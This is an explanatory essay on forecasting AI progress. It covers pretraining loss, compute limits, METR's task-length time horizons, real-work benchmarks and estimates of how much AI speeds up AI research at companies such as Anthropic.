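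He then estimated that effective compute would grow by three to six more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with about five as his best guess. Since that was about as large as the previous gap, he expected a similar jump in ability. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has by giving it such things as time to reason, access to tools and the chance to work on a long project. With all three, he found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. He went on to forecast economic growth of 30% a year or more.

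His arithmetic was reasonable, and his result is close to the one implied by Epoch AI's growth rates. The weak step is his inference from effective compute to ability at a job. Scaling laws cover only loss, and nobody has a law that converts loss into competence at a job such as running a laboratory. Loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them are easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes a line of code. One wrong step can ruin a proof while hardly changing the average. School ages are also a poor scale for a system that can recite tax law but still lose track of a simple task.

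The next few years showed that pretraining loss and ability are only loosely connected. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Their abilities changed a great deal in that time. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the best OpenAI models rose by another eight points between April and December 2025.

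Much of this gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts problems many times and the developers reward the attempts that succeed. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much such later improvements matter in open models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. His range for that fraction was 35% to 75%, and he isn't sure that it applies to the leading companies' models.

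Aschenbrenner was right to expect a large jump in ability, but through 2025 most of the jump in OpenAI's models came from what he called unhobbling. His success is therefore weaker evidence for counting orders of magnitude than it first appears. His central forecast, a model that can do an AI researcher's job, still has another year to come true.

### Longer thinking, and the later forecasts of 2025

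In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 had far more pretraining than their predecessors but did not seem much better than models that had cost far less to train. Redwood Research noted reports that companies were running out of good text, though the public evidence also fitted the simpler explanation that more pretraining on decent text no longer helped much. It added that GPT-4.5 had probably received little effective reinforcement learning. Either way, progress seemed to depend on reasoning models and their long chains of thought.

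Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in a series of essays that progress of this kind could not continue at the same rate. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason better in the same number of words or to make good use of many more words. Ord compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and concluded that most of the gain came from the extra words.

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of answers, but it pays for thinking time with every answer. If answering a question costs ten cents, thinking 100 times longer raises the cost to about $10. Another hundredfold increase raises it to about $1,000, and by then it may be cheaper to ask a person.

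Further gains from reinforcement learning looked expensive. From charts that OpenAI had published, Ord estimated that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times more thinking. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had started with very little. Once reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase would make the whole training run several times more expensive. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that if the 2025 spurt in progress came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, it was a one-time gain that moved the longer trend forward by less than a year.

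This reasoning helps explain why many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. Early in the year, some had expected the rapid gains from reasoning models to continue. By the autumn those gains looked more like a one-off, pretraining seemed to have stalled, and GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028, when *AI 2027* came out in April, to around 2030 by November.

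Ord's worry applies only if the cost of running models grows faster than the value of the work they do. A model that does ten times as much work for ten times the money is no worse a bargain than before. At the time, a commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can finish.

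Reasoning models may have brought lastingly faster progress as well as a single jump in capabilities. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress on three of four measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared. On the fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, progress continued at a steady rate. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with such tight limits. If so, the faster trend may hold only for the kinds of work that companies train models to do.

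### Pretraining loss in 2026

The belief that pretraining had stalled did not last. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that other methods mainly make use of it. He wants companies to compare their models' losses and use them in shared safety standards.

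According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Few people would have guessed that this small change separated a chatbot from a system that solves famous open problems. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but there is no way to tell from the past record what they would be.

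In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's pretraining loss figures by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. OpenAI had measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it held back from training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

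With so few models, the choice of line makes a big difference. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. From GPT-4 to the model that reached 0.76, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

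Still, a faster fall needs explaining, since a scaling law predicts a slower one when effective compute grows at a constant rate. The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then released a model, nicknamed Spud, at about the time of the break. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

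Anthropic's figures give this account some support. Techkoll reports that METR also found a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, though it was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the account because a company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on. The two companies test their models on different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

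Faster growth in compute, better training text and AI's help with research could each also explain part of the fall in loss. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it can't separate these causes. Raschka wants to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs.

Some of the curve's shape might also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which affects the average. Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

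Whatever caused the faster fall in loss, tests of ability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll reports that METR found none in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of thought, so scores can rise quickly while loss stays flat, and vice versa. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a forecast of a model's strength after pretraining but warns that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

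The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noticed something similar in the capability scores of individual companies. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's rate doubled only once, so Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. If that is right, progress should continue at the faster rate, but the two speedups are poor evidence that a third will follow.

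The rival explanations for OpenAI's fall in loss will soon be easy to tell apart. At the rate METR measured after February, a model's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should soon begin to fall more slowly.

Ord's argument looks half right today. Thinking time still can't grow a hundredfold every year or two. But forecasters who moved their dates later also had to assume that no other source of progress would take over, and pretraining did. A better-pretrained model can often solve a problem with less thinking, so the two kinds of progress reinforce each other. That is a good reason to undo much of the delay that forecasters added in 2025, but not to assume that OpenAI's loss will keep falling at its 2026 rate.

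### How long computing power can keep growing

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the largest training run a company could carry out by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10^29 operations. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, a step about as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

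Electric power set the lowest of their limits. A run of that size would need around six gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, would be complete in 2026. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but each site still needs power stations, transmission lines and permits.

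The next constraint was chip production. Very few companies can make the most advanced processors and the fast memory they need, and a new factory takes years to build. Sevilla and colleagues thought chip production would allow a training run several times larger than the power supply would, so chips are likely to matter less than power unless the power supply grows faster than they expected.

The supply of text is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up all public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Patel and Han found that better text had been the main source of efficiency in their small models, and they point out that nobody is producing a new body of text as large as the internet. Companies now train models partly on text written by other models. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Patel and Han did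 not test how far it can replace human writing elsewhere. OpenAI's falling loss is some evidence that a shortage has not stopped progress yet, but OpenAI measured it on code, where model-written training text is easiest to produce.

The main constraint on larger training runs may be money. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would cost about 33 times as much after four years. The largest run that Sevilla and colleagues considered possible would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Companies will spend that much only if investors expect the resulting model to earn it back.

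These limits affect the growth rate in a forecast as well as its date. If compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level in late 2028, sooner than Sevilla and colleagues thought possible. So growth probably has to slow before 2030. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. An increase that now takes four years would then take a little over seven.

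A forecast based on computing power should therefore assign a higher chance to transformative AI arriving in each of the next few years than in each year of the 2030s. If it hasn't arrived by about 2030, the same method implies a longer wait, unless better algorithms make up for the slower growth in computing power.

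## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

Even a perfect forecast of computing power or loss would not show what work the resulting model could do. METR tried to measure this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

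### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The original 170 tasks ranged from small chores that take a few seconds to research-engineering problems that take a working day.

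The model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/β).

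METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These estimates imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so 50% doesn't mean an even chance on every task. Someone who learns which tasks the model can do reliably can get more use out of it than the 50% figure suggests.

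### The record so far

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows five of these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) cites in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
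| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

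The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster in recent years. On the new tasks, METR found that it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with every 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

The speed-up was not obvious in August 2025, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put that year's doubling time at 135 days and judged progress to be only somewhat faster than before. He had thought models might handle eight-hour tasks by then, but they were far short of that. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

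By the spring of 2026 the best models could complete tasks too long for the test to measure. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

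Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon of any model at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Astra may not be the best model on such tasks, since METR (2026) judged Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks whose results can be verified.

### When a model might do a month's work

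A working month is about 167 hours. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, it has to grow 4.2-fold, which takes about 2.06 doublings (log₂ 4.2). Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-month task at 50% success | February 2028 | late June 2027 |
| One-month task at 80% success | July 2029 | March 2028 |

The second row assumes that the 80% horizon stays about 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. That adds almost two and a half doublings.

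In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the measure wrote in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026) that the long-run trend would reach a working month in 2030. The best horizon has since grown so much that the projected date is now early 2028, even if growth immediately returns to its old rate.

Growth could also keep speeding up. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so if such an AI is coming, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any fixed doubling time allows. The researcher thinks this is a good argument, but there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's model, which uses horizons to forecast dates for automated research, changing only the assumption about this acceleration can move the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

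### How precise the figures are

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* argues that 14 tasks drove the results people discussed throughout 2025. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

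METR mostly accepts that its estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) ranked the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. When it changed the task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR argues that the growth rate matters more than any single model's horizon and is much easier to measure when horizons range from seconds to hours.

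An independent check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports that defence. It added the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. In the extrapolation above, an error of that size would shift the dates by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slow rate and four at the fast one. AI could then reach a month-long horizon at 50% success as early as February 2027 or as late as October 2028.

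The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished sooner than a typical professional. The long tasks would then take a typical professional longer than METR thinks, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. METR's guesses about the long tasks that nobody has timed could also be wrong in either direction.

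Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the chart probably overstates their progress in those years. But the horizon has since grown without slowing, from one hour to about 40, over a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

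### Tidy tasks and messy ones

The most serious objection is that METR may be testing AI on the kind of task it does best. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score, and companies train models by reinforcement learning on this kind of problem. METR found in its first paper that models did worse on messier tasks, and later that models scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

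METR replies that horizons also grow exponentially in other fields, though from different starting points. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The November update includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who with Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

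Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the objection furthest. He compares METR's chart with figures from inside Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which cover work that the companies' own staff gave to AI. He calculates that the chart implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI, which works out at about 12 minutes.

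The size of that gap is doubtful. Naam estimated the 26.7-hour figure from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR had not measured it. METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, and doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about six and a half hours by September. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the jobs that staff hand over are impossible, no model will reach 80% at any length. This problem, which Naam discusses, may explain some of the gap.

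Even with the lower figure, the chart's horizon is about 30 times as long as the one inside OpenAI. If real work lags behind METR's tasks by a fixed factor of 30 to 100, it is five to seven doublings behind, which means a delay of about one and a half to two years at the fast rate and three to four at the slow one. Forecasters could add that delay to their dates. But Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than expected from the chart. If that continues, the lag will widen and the chart will become a steadily worse guide to real work. Five months of data from one company can't settle whether the slower growth will continue.

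### Success half the time

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of their assignments. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so higher reliability arrives later on the same trend. The similar rates are weaker evidence than they look, because METR calculates both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. Improvement on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at easy tasks.

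For some work, even an 80% success rate is far too low. METR mentions in its list of limitations that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. Nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet, because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would score below 99%.

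In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord showed that METR's early results roughly fit a simple model in which an AI has the same chance of failing irrecoverably in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, from 50% at one horizon to 25% at two. With a 40-hour horizon, an AI would have about a 6% chance of completing a month-long project and a 99% chance of completing a half-hour task. For the same horizon, METR's logistic curve, with GPT-5's steepness, gives higher success rates on long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. It gives about 24% for the month-long project and reaches 99% only for tasks of eight or nine minutes. Both curves fit the middle of the data, where METR has most of its tasks, but they disagree on the shortest and longest tasks, which matter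 most for deciding what work to give an AI.

### From a long task to a job

Nobody knows what time horizon would be equivalent to a job. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the project would often need much less time. Most month-long projects also involve other people, and none of the tasks in METR's earlier sets required a model to work with anyone. A three-year horizon might therefore mean that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

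Doubling the horizon also does not halve the work left for people, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Even a model that could do a whole job might go unused for years if organisations are slow to change.

Paid freelance work provides a useful check because the tasks come from real clients. The *Remote Labor Index*, published in October 2025 by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed for money, in fields such as video production, architecture, game design and data analysis. The median project took them about 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would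 accept the AI's version as at least as good.

The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

METR's curve gives GPT-5 about a 21% chance of completing an 11.5-hour software task, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. With a 40-hour horizon and an equally steep curve, Astra's chance would be about 73%, but it completed about 21%. By this rough comparison, which treats every project as if it were of median length, the curve overestimated the success rate by a factor of about 12 for GPT-5 and about 3.5 for Astra. On this evidence, AI performance on paid work is getting closer to what METR's curve predicts, which is the opposite of what Naam found inside OpenAI.

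Fable 5.2 still fails at almost three projects in five. When Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures of the 2025 agents, they found poor quality in about 46%, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies between files in 15%, with some projects counted more than once. Fable 5.2 succeeds often enough that it has presumably stopped submitting empty files. Most of its remaining failures are probably complete but not good enough, especially in video, design and architecture, where the model has to look at its own work to find the flaws. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all freelance work.

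Epoch AI ran a stricter test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The organisation gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

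## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Even a model that can't replace AI researchers and engineers can make them faster, which may bring better models sooner. People measure this effect in two ways that are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes a researcher or engineer. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Labour uplift can be large while research acceleration stays small, for example if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

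### Trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known test of how much AI speeds up people's work. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

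That result comes from models with a time horizon of about an hour and is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a new study with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have sped up either group.

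METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some of them off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while several AI agents ran at once, so they struggled to say how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

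Most of the evidence about the models of 2026 therefore comes from surveys and from companies' own data. But people are poor judges of their own speed-up. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about theirs. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

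AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because it changes which tasks they choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. She has worked 40 times as fast, but her project hardly needed the dashboard, and she would never have built it without AI. Adding up the hours "saved" on such tasks therefore overestimates how much researchers gain from AI.

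Some people also overstate the value of what they produce. METR examined the seven respondents who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

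### From faster coding to faster research

Even a perfect measure of coding speed would not tell us how much faster research goes. AI researchers also choose problems, interpret results, talk to colleagues and wait for computers. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it for computer programs in 1967. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

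overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If half of a 16-hour project is coding, making coding eight times faster cuts that part from eight hours to one. The other work still takes eight hours, so the whole project takes nine hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take eight hours.

| Coding as a share of the work | Overall speed-up if coding is 8× faster | Overall speed-up if coding is instant |
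| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 75% | 2.9× | 4× |
| 90% | 4.7× | 10× |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

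The 80% figure is the least informative of these. A model that typed every line from an engineer's dictation would write 100% of the code but save little time. The poll is a little more informative, but it has the usual problems of self-reported productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and found that the survey gave little evidence about risk.

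AI has also begun to speed up some of the research work that surrounds coding. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success for this test in advance, and it says Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals.

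Anthropic tested its models' research judgement, with a more modest result. It found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked the models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The test doesn't show that AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly and used another copy of Claude to judge the answers. But it does suggest that models are improving at a part of research that faster coding doesn't help with.

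Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers behind the time horizon, thinks Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies an uplift larger than 1.8. If coding was half the work and every project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code people produced, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. Either much of the new code is worth little, or they have changed how they work, perhaps by using code to test ideas they would once have debated.

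Kwa starts from the second possibility. He uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs:

R = C^0.5 × N^0.5

R is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. The equal exponents correspond to spending half the time on each. If C grows eightfold and N doesn't change, R grows by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. He then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the result changed little over a wide range. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will shift their time to other work, so coding must have become more than 20 times faster to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speedup is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers will spend most of their time coding.

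The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.8 times as long for the same purpose, Anthropic's real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also of little use, the uplift is about 1.5. Kwa argues that longer code can't explain most of the rise, because output per person grew from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. His central guess is an uplift of about 2.5, not counting any help with work other than coding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

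An uplift of that size would less than double the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a model in which progress in software, meaning better algorithms and training methods, is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, multiplying labour by 2.8 without adding compute speeds up software progress about 1.8 times. Capabilities would speed up even less, since they also depend on the size of training runs.

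### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published an estimate of research acceleration itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To produce it, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

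Anthropic also showed METR the scores of models it had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
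| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years' worth of progress in one. Including its unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

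The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical method. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Its overall judgement also draws on other evidence, most of which readers can't see, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgement.

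METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later rate look more impressive. Epoch AI found that progress had also sped up when reasoning models arrived, so an acceleration doesn't have to come from AI's help with research.

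The index mostly covers well-specified tasks that a program can grade, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. METR doesn't know how far the gains extend to messier work. Even so, few people had expected the pace to double on any measure. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The investigators had no obvious wish to contradict their own forecasts, which is a reason to take the result seriously.

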